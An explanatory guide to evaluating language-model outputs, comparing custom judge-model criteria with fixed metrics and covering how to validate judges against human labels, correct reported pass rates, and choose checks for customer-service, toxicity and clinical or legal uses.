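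The examples also need to resemble real outputs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on Zhang and Yang's 48 test proposals, but 0.73 SD stricter on a larger set. The two versions put a third of the larger set on different sides of the cut-off. Converting the scores reduced that to 19%, which may still be too many if each case is a customer's complaint or a student's grade.

All these repairs are easier while the old judge is still available. Teams that use Perspective have until 31 December to score a sample of their own texts with both the old classifier and its replacement.

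## How is a judge or metric checked against people?

The procedure is the same for a custom criterion and a fixed metric. People label a sample of outputs, and the evaluator compares their labels with the verdicts of the judge or metric:

1. Choose outputs like those the check will grade in use, with enough faulty ones to measure how many it catches.
2. Have at least two people who know the standard label every output, without seeing each other's labels or the check's verdicts.
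3. Use one part of the labelled outputs to revise the prompt or choose a cut-off.
4. Run the final version on the rest.
5. Report the share of faulty outputs it catches and the share of good ones it passes, each with a margin of error.

The sample used to check a judge should be as hard as the judge's real task. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues) found that judges' scores correlated very weakly with human ratings when the models being compared were about equally good. Developers often face this case, because a new version of an assistant usually differs only slightly from the last one. A judge that can tell a strong model from a weak one may still be useless for choosing between two similar versions.

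The labellers need training too. For *Judge's Verdict*, experts studied model examples and then had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks. The shop can do something simpler, such as having two managers label 20 replies and discuss their disagreements before labelling the real sample.

Independent labels show how much people agree. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, three experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Narayanan (2026) notes in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. The second round may have corrected some slips, but 0.71 doesn't measure how much experts agree when they rate independently.

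Testing on separate outputs matters because a developer can revise a prompt until it handles 50 replies perfectly and still fails on the next 50. If the developer looks at the test errors and revises the prompt again, the next check needs a new test set.

The evaluator should report the judge's miss rate and false positive rate separately, because equally accurate judges can make opposite mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested different judge designs on exam answers. On the answers where nearly all the designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a miss and every error by GPT-5.5 was a false positive.

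### How many labels are enough?

The margin of error for a catch rate depends on the number of faulty outputs in the sample, however many good ones there are. For a rate r measured on n outputs, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If the shop's judge catches 30 of 50 faulty replies, its measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%.

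Finding 50 faulty replies takes a lot of reading when faults are rare. Suppose a tenth of the shop's replies refuse a refund, and a fifth of those don't offer a human agent. Then 2% of all replies break the rule, so a random sample of 2,500 would contain about 50 faulty ones. But only refusals can break this rule, so the shop doesn't need to label the other replies.

| Faulty replies in the sample | Margin for a 60% catch rate | Refusals to label | Random replies to label |
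|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 50 | 500 |
| 50 | 14 points | 250 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 10 points | 500 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The 150 labels suggested earlier therefore give only a rough result. If 50 of the refusals are used to tune the prompt, the other 100 contain about 20 faulty ones, and the margin of error on the catch rate is 21 points. That is enough to spot a judge that misses nearly all faulty refusals, but not to choose between judges with catch rates of 60% and 70%.

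Other faults are harder to filter for. To find invented promises, the shop could look at customer complaints or at the replies with the worst faithfulness scores. It can't use only replies that the judge flagged, since these include none of the faults the judge missed. The shop could also have a model write faulty replies on purpose, but detectors tend to find such faults much more easily than natural ones.

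### Correcting a reported pass rate

A judge's errors also distort the pass rate it reports. Suppose the shop labels 250 refusals and finds 200 good and 50 faulty. The judge passes 194 of the good ones (97%) and catches 30 of the faulty ones (60%). It then passes 85% of 1,000 new refusals. If t is the true share of good replies, the judge passes 97% of t and 40% of the rest:

0.85 = 0.97 × t + 0.40 × (1 − t)

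Solving for t gives

t = (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.57 = 79%

In general, with p for the reported pass rate, g for the share of good outputs that the judge passes and c for its catch rate,

t = (p + c − 1) / (g + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and shows that the error can go in either direction. This judge overstates the pass rate if fewer than 93% of replies are good, because the faulty replies it passes outnumber the good ones it fails, and understates it above 93%. For example, if 98% of replies were good, it would pass about 96%.

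The corrected rate has a margin of its own, which depends on the n outputs that the judge graded, the m₀ faulty ones used to measure c and the m₁ good ones used to measure g:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × g(1 − g)/m₁ ) / (g + c − 1)

In the example this comes to 7 points, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 86%, which just includes the uncorrected 85%. Lee and colleagues adjust the inputs slightly to make the interval more accurate for small samples. About half of the value under the square root comes from the 50 faulty replies, so labelling more of those would reduce the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 labels of each kind and using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. In one of their examples, a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and catches 70% of bad ones needs about 200 labels for an interval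 less than 10 points wide.

The shop could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. People rated 200 of the 250 refusals good, which is 80% with a margin of 5 points. That is more precise than the corrected figure, so the judge doesn't improve the estimate for this batch. A judge that caught 90% of faulty replies would reduce the margin to about 4 points. The weaker judge becomes useful only in later months, when the shop can correct the judge's pass rates without labelling another 250 replies.

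Reusing the error rates in this way works only if they stay the same. The denominator g + c − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and faulty outputs equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the model Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers by one model, Qwen 2.5, and 0.09 for answers by another, Gemma 3. When one set of error rates was used for both models, the corrected scores could rank the worse model higher with high confidence. A developer who compares two assistants should therefore label outputs from both.

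A method called PPI++ is less fragile. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which outputs people happened to label:

t = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people pass 80% of the labelled replies, and the judge passes 87% of those same labelled replies but 85% of all replies. The labelled sample was probably slightly better than average, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls from 80% to 78%. The program chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is near 0 if the judge's verdicts barely predict the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and finds PPI++ more precise for pass/fail verdicts. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ also performed better with poor judges. But Lee and colleagues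 show that methods of this kind become biased if the labelled outputs differ from the rest, for instance because the evaluator deliberately collected extra faulty ones. Their own formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the 1978 formula to a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its count of similar pairs among 65,704. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates. They redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. If the shop grades several replies from each conversation,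 it should redraw whole conversations for the same reason.

No formula can correct the results of a judge that reports no faults at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A reported fault rate of 0% from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. The paper adds that any rate above zero from this judge is an undercount, but that holds only if the judge rarely flags good outputs. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good outputs will report a fault rate of 1% even when there are no faults.

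### Can a judge replace a person?

People make mistakes and disagree too, so a judge's error rate doesn't show whether it is good enough. A kappa of 0.6 may be poor on a task where people reach 0.9 and excellent on one where they reach 0.5. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare the judge with individual human raters.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs. For the shop, with three managers and 100 replies, it works like this:

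1. Set aside the first manager's labels.
2. For each reply, compare the judge's verdict and the first manager's verdict with those of the other two managers. Suppose the judge matches them at least as well as the first manager on 94 replies, and the first manager matches them at least as well as the judge on 95. (Ties count for both.)
3. Subtract an allowance from the manager's figure, since a judge model is much cheaper than a person. With an allowance of 10 points, the comparison is 94% against 85%.
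4. Use a statistical test to check that the judge's lead isn't just luck. If it passes, the judge has beaten this manager.
5. Repeat with each of the other managers, using a stricter standard of proof because there are several tests. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning did not bring a similar benefit. A developer who tries all 24 combinations and keeps the best should confirm its result on new labels, because it may have passed by luck.

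When faults are rare, a judge can pass this test without catching any of them. Suppose all three managers agree that 2 of the 100 replies are faulty. A judge that approves every reply does worse than each manager on only those 2, which is well within the allowance, so it would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and the shop would need it.

The test also requires the same people to label all the outputs, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. It needs at least three human labels per output, from anyone. A program draws three of the labels for each output, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this many times with randomly redrawn outputs. By default, the replacement may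 increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most a tenth. For example, if alpha among the people is 0.70, disagreement may rise from 0.30 to 0.33, so alpha may fall to 0.67. The judge passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Because alpha corrects for chance, this version penalizes a judge that passes everything much more heavily. In the example with two faulty replies, replacing one manager with that judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5.

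Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using it when alpha among the people is below 0.2, because they then share hardly any standard for the judge to preserve.

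*Judge's Verdict* describes a different test and applies it to a fixed metric, Ragas' answer accuracy score. For this metric, a judge model compares an answer with a reference answer twice, with the texts in a different order each time, and the program averages the two scores. The test has two steps:

1. The judge's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average scores of three experts.
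2. The judge's average kappa with the individual experts must be close to the experts' kappa with each other, or higher. The experts' average was 0.801. (The 0.79 given earlier is a version of kappa for all three raters at once.)

The second step catches judges that are consistently too harsh or too lenient. In the paper's illustration, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

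Of 54 models, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. *Judge's Verdict* describes 23 of these as human-like and four as "super-consistent", meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The data don't seem precise enough to support this distinction. The four models had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above 0.801, and the measure of normal human variation comes from only three pairs of experts. A judge can also agree closely with each person by always giving the most typical verdict, which doesn't make it better than people at hard cases.

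Passing one of these tests shows that a judge is about as good as another rater of the same kind. The shop still needs the two error rates to decide how many flags to review.

### Which people?

Narayanan found that the same judge can look good or useless depending on the raters. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each one for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan also had Qwen2.5-32B rate the summaries, then compared its scores with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average. The table gives the range of correlations across the four qualities.

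| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge model and experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge model and crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so they weren't guessing. But they must have been rating something different from the experts, because the experts' ratings predicted theirs as badly as the judge's did. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to one 64 times its size raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

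The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article was summarised, but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. Differences between systems explained about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowdworkers' ratings therefore can't help a developer choose the best summariser, even though both panels are reliable by the usual measures.

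The study doesn't establish why the panels differ. The experts saw each other's scores, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so both the procedure and the people differed. The study also covers only one dataset, since few others include two separate panels. Narayanan points to a similar result in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems in substantially different orders.

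Who should rate the replies depends on what the check is for. The shop's manager should label replies for the human-agent rule, because the manager decides what counts as an offer. If the shop wants to know whether replies are easy to understand, customers would be better raters than the manager, who already knows the policy.

Checking a judge against other judge models can't replace checking it against people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three judge models and three people grade legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the judge models but 0.09 among the people, and each judge's correlation with the people's average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share their own grading pattern. That may be right, but the people agreed so little that their average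 is a very noisy basis for comparison.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, avoided this problem with nine raters who agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs. The raters scored 300 answers by GPT-2, a very weak model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then scored each answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. A judge whose scores are stable across reruns can therefore still be wrong.

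### When more than one verdict is defensible

Many studies combine several people's ratings into one label and treat it as the correct answer. This works badly when people have good reasons to disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of rated software texts. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code) from 0 to 4 on how well each message described the change and the reason for it. All six gave the same rating to only 9% of the messages for the description and 21% for the reason. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

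Judge models can appear to outperform people on disputed items. Suppose three people rate a message 1, 2 and 4, and their combined label is the median, 2. A judge that gives a safe middle rating of 2 matches the label exactly, while two of the three people are off by one or two points. The comparison is unfair because the judge is compared with a combined label that smooths out individual opinions, while people are usually compared with each other one by one. Selecting disputed items makes the comparison even less fair. These items were chosen because people disagreed about them, so human agreement on them has to be low, whereas the judge's ratings played no part in the selection.

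He et al. corrected for the first problem by comparing each person with the median of the other raters. To check for the second, they removed one person from the panel, used the remaining people's ratings to pick the disputed items, and treated the removed person as the "judge". On disputed code summaries, this human judge showed the same apparent advantage in rating content as GPT-4-turbo had, so the advantage came from the method. Over all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with the combined label less well than a person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

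The form that raters fill in can create disagreement too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to choose one. People and judge models may settle such cases differently. Suppose 80 of 100 comments are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, the other 20 could reasonably be called either, and people call those 20 toxic to be safe.

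| | Clear comments | Ambiguous comments | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 of 80 correct | Calls all 20 harmless | 80% |
| Judge B | 70 of 80 correct | Calls all 20 toxic | 90% |

Judge B has the higher agreement, although it made ten clear mistakes and judge A made none. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. They found that the usual method could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when they allowed for such ambiguity.

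One remedy is to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it. The evaluator can then count either verdict as correct for the ambiguous outputs and report how many there were. The shop can also have one manager decide the borderline cases for its own rule and add those decisions to the criterion, but nobody has the authority to decide what all readers should find toxic.

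### How often do researchers check?

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, also titled *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), fewer than 8% of all 3,334 papers on text generation had checked a judge model against people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, cited earlier, misstate this as a share of only the papers that used a judge. That share must be higher, because the 3,334 papers include some that didn't use one.

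The survey found 433 papers with both judge scores and human ratings, and 254 of them (59%) compared the two. The other 179 did not, although the comparison would have taken very little extra work. Researchers who use a judge without collecting human ratings may be relying on an earlier check of the same judge, which is reasonable if the task, prompt and model are all the same.

In studies that compared judges with people, average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the quality being judged and the type of correlation. Judges matched people best on overall quality and less well on fluency. For several qualities, including factuality, the survey found only three to eight results.

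Human evaluation is also often poorly documented. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers by hand and more than 1,800 with the help of a language model, and found that many leave out who the raters were or what they were asked to judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers don't agree on what human judgment is or how to collect it, so a judge that matches human ratings may only be reproducing a poor measurement. Narayanan's two panels show why the missing details matter, because a reader can't interpret a correlation of 0.55 or 0.04 without knowing who the raters were.

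## When is each the better choice?

A fixed metric is better when its definition matches the fault that matters, or when scores must be comparable with other people's. A custom criterion is better for a fault specific to one application. If a few lines of code can detect the fault, a team needs neither. Much of the published advice is more one-sided, and a lot of it comes from people who sell courses, tools or models.

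### The published advice

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise against ready-made metrics in their hamel.dev guide. In *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025), they argue that scores for qualities such as helpfulness or coherence may have nothing to do with what an application needs, so a good score doesn't show that the application works. They quote a teaching assistant on their course, who warns of "an illusion of confidence that is unjustified". They recommend pass/fail checks for faults that a team has seen in its own outputs. *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) gives the example of an estate agent's assistant that offers viewings at unavailable times, a fault that code can catch but ROUGE won't.

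Husain and Shankar sell a course on evaluation and describe their advice as "sharp opinions" that won't hold in every case. Braintrust, which sells an evaluation platform and offers a free library of ready-made metrics, agrees with them about custom metrics. It says every serious team eventually writes its own because a generic metric contains "someone else's requirements". Braintrust has customers for both kinds, so its view is less self-serving than it might be.

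The objection is strongest for vague qualities. Husain and Shankar themselves accept faithfulness and answer relevance as a framework for testing RAG systems, as long as the team adapts the prompts and checks the judge against human labels. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists "overly generic metrics" as a mistake, but by this OpenAI means relying on them alone. One of the guide's examples requires transcript summaries to reach 0.40 on a version of ROUGE and 80% for coherence on G-Eval.

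In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) recommend nearly the opposite order. They advise starting with formulas such as BLEU or exact match, which are easier to interpret and reproduce. If these don't agree with human judgment, they recommend trying a judge that a third party has developed and validated, and writing a custom judge only if that also fails.

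Google Cloud recommends that users start with its adaptive rubrics and try adding guidelines to them before writing a custom static rubric, which needs careful design to give consistent results. Google sells the service that generates and runs the rubrics.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using code where possible, judge models where necessary, and people mainly to check the judges. In its example of an assistant handling a refund, code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, and finished within ten turns. A judge model uses a custom rubric to check for empathy, a clear explanation, and faithfulness to the policy the assistant looked up.

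### Testing the arguments

Van Mullem and colleagues based their recommended order on their experience with a programming course, for which they ended up using a custom judge. They rejected BLEU, ROUGE and exact match as unsuitable for open-ended answers. They then tried ready-made judges, including G-Eval, but found the scores hard to explain and inconsistent between runs. The custom judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 by how many of an expert's teaching points the answer covers. On 100 answers, it gave the same score as an expert 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.655.

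Van Mullem and colleagues revised the judge's prompt using the same 100 answers on which they measured agreement, so agreement on new answers would probably be lower. But their project shows that a team can follow that order and still have to write its own criterion.

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds more directly. Their program selects up to five metrics and weights them to predict human ratings. They gave it a collection of existing metrics, criteria a language model wrote for the task, or both. The table shows Kendall rank correlations with human ratings or choices.

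| Task | Existing metrics | Model-written criteria | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
| Product descriptions | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| Code completion | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| Travel planning | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

The collection included metrics designed for the first two tasks but none for the others. Existing metrics did better on chatbot helpfulness, as expected, and the written criteria did much better on product descriptions and travel planning. On code completion, however, existing metrics had a small lead even though none were designed for it. The product and travel datasets are also small, with 100 and 72 outputs.

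On these two small datasets, adding existing metrics to the written criteria made the predictions worse. With many candidate metrics and few labels, some metrics will match the ratings by luck. Ryan and colleagues therefore use only the written criteria when there are fewer than 80 labelled outputs, and add existing metrics when there are more. A team that follows Van Mullem's order and tries dozens of ready-made metrics on 40 labels could easily pick one that only seems to work.

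Trying only one or two plausible metrics, though, costs little. At the earlier prices, running Ragas faithfulness on the shop's 150 labelled replies costs about a dollar. Once the shop has the labels, it hardly matters whether it tries the ready-made metric before or after writing its own criterion, because it can compare the errors of both on the same replies.

The guides also differ on whether to write checks before seeing any outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend it, because writing a test forces a team to decide what success means. hamel.dev generally advises against it, because teams can't predict how a language model will fail, but makes an exception for known constraints such as "never mention competitors". Langfuse, another company that sells evaluation tools, recommends checking compliance and safety rules from the first day, even if the system has never broken them. The shop's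 human-agent rule is a known constraint, so the shop can write a criterion for it before launch and refine it later.

Custom criteria can also create false confidence. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) advises businesses to build their own tests but warns that rubrics can put too much weight on superficial items. Husain's *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026) lists both unverified judges and generic metrics as pitfalls.

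### Using fixed metrics to find outputs to read

Even if a fixed metric's scores are too unreliable to report, a team can use them to decide which outputs to read first. A false positive then adds only a minute or two of reading.

However, sorting outputs by score misses some faults. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, point out that a classifier favours problems it can already detect, and that customer complaints leave out faults nobody reports. The faulty headphones reply has a perfect faithfulness score, so it would be at the bottom of the shop's reading list. Husain and Shankar recommend including some random outputs in every batch. Of 20 replies a week, the shop could choose 10 by low faithfulness, 5 from complaints and unusually long conversations, and 5 at random.

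The shop can fairly estimate its fault rate only from the random replies, not from the whole batch. If 6 of the 10 low-scoring replies are faulty, this doesn't mean that 60% of all replies are. Collecting enough random replies would take many weeks.

### A decision procedure

A team can answer these questions separately for each fault it wants to detect:

1. Can code check it? Code suits facts with a definite answer, such as whether a link is present or a refund went through. The team should still test the code on unusual but correct outputs. Anthropic describes a benchmark that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, its score rose from 42% to 95%.
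2. Does a fixed definition match the fault that matters? The team can read the metric's definition and run it on a few faulty outputs and a few good ones that look similar. A familiar name isn't enough. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used Perspective's toxicity scores to detect political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even with the best cut-off, F1 was only 0.33.
3. Must the scores compare with other people's? If so, everyone needs the same definition, version, judge model and test questions. A team can run its own criterion as well and report the two scores separately.
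4. How many outputs will the check grade? For a small number, people may be cheaper than a judge.
5. Are labels available? Without them, a team can use a metric or judge to choose what to read, but it shouldn't trust the pass rate.
6. What does each error cost? If misses are expensive, the check should flag more and people should review the flags. If the check blocks replies before customers see them, every false positive withholds a good reply, so the check must rarely flag good replies.

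The fourth question has a rough break-even point. Let S be the cost of setting up the judge, R the cost of having a person grade or review one output, c the judge's fee per output and f the share of outputs it flags for review. The judge is cheaper than having people grade everything when the number of outputs is more than

N = S / (R − c − f × R)

With the shop's earlier figures ($250 for setup, $1 per review, 0.45 cents per verdict and 6.7% of replies flagged), the break-even number of outputs, N, is about 270. A team that will grade fewer than this in total should probably just read them. People also catch faults that no criterion mentions.

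The answers lead to different choices in three typical cases.

| | Shop assistant | Public toxicity comparison | Clinical or legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can code check it? | Partly | No | Only details |
| Does a fixed definition match? | For invented promises | If readers accept the definition | Rarely |
| Must scores compare with others'? | No | Yes | Yes, if several teams use the test |
| How many outputs? | 10,000 a month | Thousands per model | Hundreds to thousands |
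| Who supplies the labels? | A manager | People who represent the readers | Qualified experts |
| Which error costs most? | A missed false promise | A wrong ranking | A missed dangerous answer |
| Choice | Code, faithfulness and two custom criteria | A fixed metric | Expert-written criteria for each case |

### The shop assistant

To catch invented promises, the shop can use a ready-made faithfulness metric and flag any reply with an unsupported claim. This metric fits because the shop wants every statement about refunds, deadlines and postage to come from its policy. To stop the metric from flagging offers of a human agent, the shop can add a line to the source text saying that customers can speak to one.

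The human-agent rule needs a custom criterion because no ready-made metric includes it. A second custom criterion could cover tone: "Fail the reply if the customer mentions a death, an illness or an accident and the reply ignores it." A judge model that reads both messages can catch a cheerful reply to a bereaved customer, which a toxicity classifier would pass.

Code can check the assistant's claims about its own actions. If the assistant writes "I've passed your request to a colleague", a program can search the shop's records for the handover.

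At the earlier prices, the faithfulness metric and the two custom criteria together cost $105 for 10,000 replies. If a tenth of the replies refuse a refund and the shop's records show which ones, running the human-agent check on only those replies reduces its cost to $2.

If the 150 labels show that most of the faithfulness flags are wrong, the shop should replace the metric with a custom criterion limited to claims about money, deadlines and rights. If the assistant always offered an agent through the same link, code could check for that link and replace the human-agent judge. If the assistant began to issue refunds itself, the shop would need more code checks like those in Anthropic's example. If the assistant handled only 50 conversations a month, the manager could read them all.

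### A public comparison of models for toxicity

A public comparison needs a fixed metric so that other people can repeat the comparison and add models later. Because Perspective is closing, organisers of comparisons that use it need a replacement they can download and keep. Hartmann and colleagues say that whoever builds a successor should define toxicity, state for whom the definition holds, and document and number every change.

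A trained classifier, a guard model, or a downloadable judge model with a published prompt can meet these requirements. Given Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, a judge may be suitable for comparing how severe toxicity is. A written criterion that everyone uses with the same model is in effect a fixed metric.

The organisers should give every model the same prompts, store the outputs and score them all in one run with a published cut-off. They also need enough outputs to rank the models reliably. Suppose 2% of one model's outputs are toxic and 3% of another's. With 1,000 outputs each, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.4 points, so the measured ranking could easily be wrong even if the classifier makes no mistakes. With 10,000 each, the margin is about 0.4 points. The classifier's own errors add to this and can differ between models, so people should label a sample of each model's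 outputs.

If readers care more about dangerous answers than rude ones, the organisers could use AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. It covers twelve hazard categories in single exchanges, and a group of open safety models marks the responses. MLCommons keeps some test prompts hidden so that developers can't tune their systems to them. The grades run from Poor to Excellent, and MLCommons sets them relative to the two small open models that perform best on the benchmark. A system's grade could therefore change if MLCommons adopted safer reference models, even if the system stayed the same.

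The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of metric. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse when users tried to bypass its safeguards. A public comparison should report results for the two conditions separately.

A company that is only choosing a model for its own product doesn't need a public metric. The maker of a children's app, for example, could write its own policy and have a judge model apply it to whole conversations. The organisers of a public comparison should avoid any classifier that a developer has used to filter training data.

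### Clinical and legal advice

No general definition can specify what a particular patient or client needs to hear. Examples on hamel.dev include a medical assistant that confuses adult and child doses and a legal assistant that confuses jurisdictions. Experts should therefore write criteria for each test question, as physicians did for HealthBench.

A judge using such criteria can agree well with experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a judge that graded health answers on many yes/no criteria had a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for a judge that gave an overall score based on general principles. The criteria and the principles may also have differed in content, so the yes/no format may not explain the whole improvement.

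Custom criteria need specific wording. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that leaves too much to the judge. "Tells the patient which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance" is easier to check. When two groups of physicians graded the same responses in *ClinConsensus* (2026), their disagreements often involved plausible but vague answers that didn't spell out emergency thresholds or follow-up plans. Experts in the human rights study agreed very little about comprehensiveness, so criteria for legal questions could cover individual points instead, such as whether the answer gives the deadline for an appeal. Code can check whether a cited case exists.

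A rubric written by experts can still be flawed. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some of these criteria award full points for "at least one of the following". If such a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three warning signs, an answer that mentions only one sign gets all 6. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into equally weighted parts, so that answer would get 2 points. When they regraded the same answers, scores in the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points.

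When Dixit and Hosseini split all the combined items, including those that required "all of the following", the overall scores of six models fell by about 1 to 3 points, but their ranking stayed the same. These items therefore matter little for choosing the best model on the test, but they could determine whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark. Splitting them isn't always right, because the physician may have wanted only one warning sign.

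*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a quick test for rubrics. A clinician compares three to five AI-written notes on the same patient, picks the best and the worst, and writes a rubric. A judge model then scores both notes repeatedly, and the rubric passes only if the worst note's highest score is below the best note's lowest. If the best note scores 82, 84 and 85 and the worst scores 60, 66 and 83, the rubric fails because 83 is above 82. The test catches rubrics that don't reflect the clinician's judgment at all, but telling the best note from the worst is easier than telling two good notes apart.

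Evaluators need to check the judge against experts. Before grading Google's health answers, Agnoli and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 3,000 HealthBench responses that physicians had already graded. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") was 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 in the HealthBench paper. This match shows they had set up the judge correctly, but a score this far below 1 also means the judge often disagreed with individual physicians. A dangerous answer should fail whatever its total score, and an expert should review the answers that decide whether a system is safe to launch.

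Rubrics written for each case don't work for live advice. A provider would have to use general criteria for known dangers, such as a child receiving an adult dose, and have experts read the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. If no experts are available to write or check the criteria, a model can draft them, but the scores would not be good enough evidence to justify a launch.
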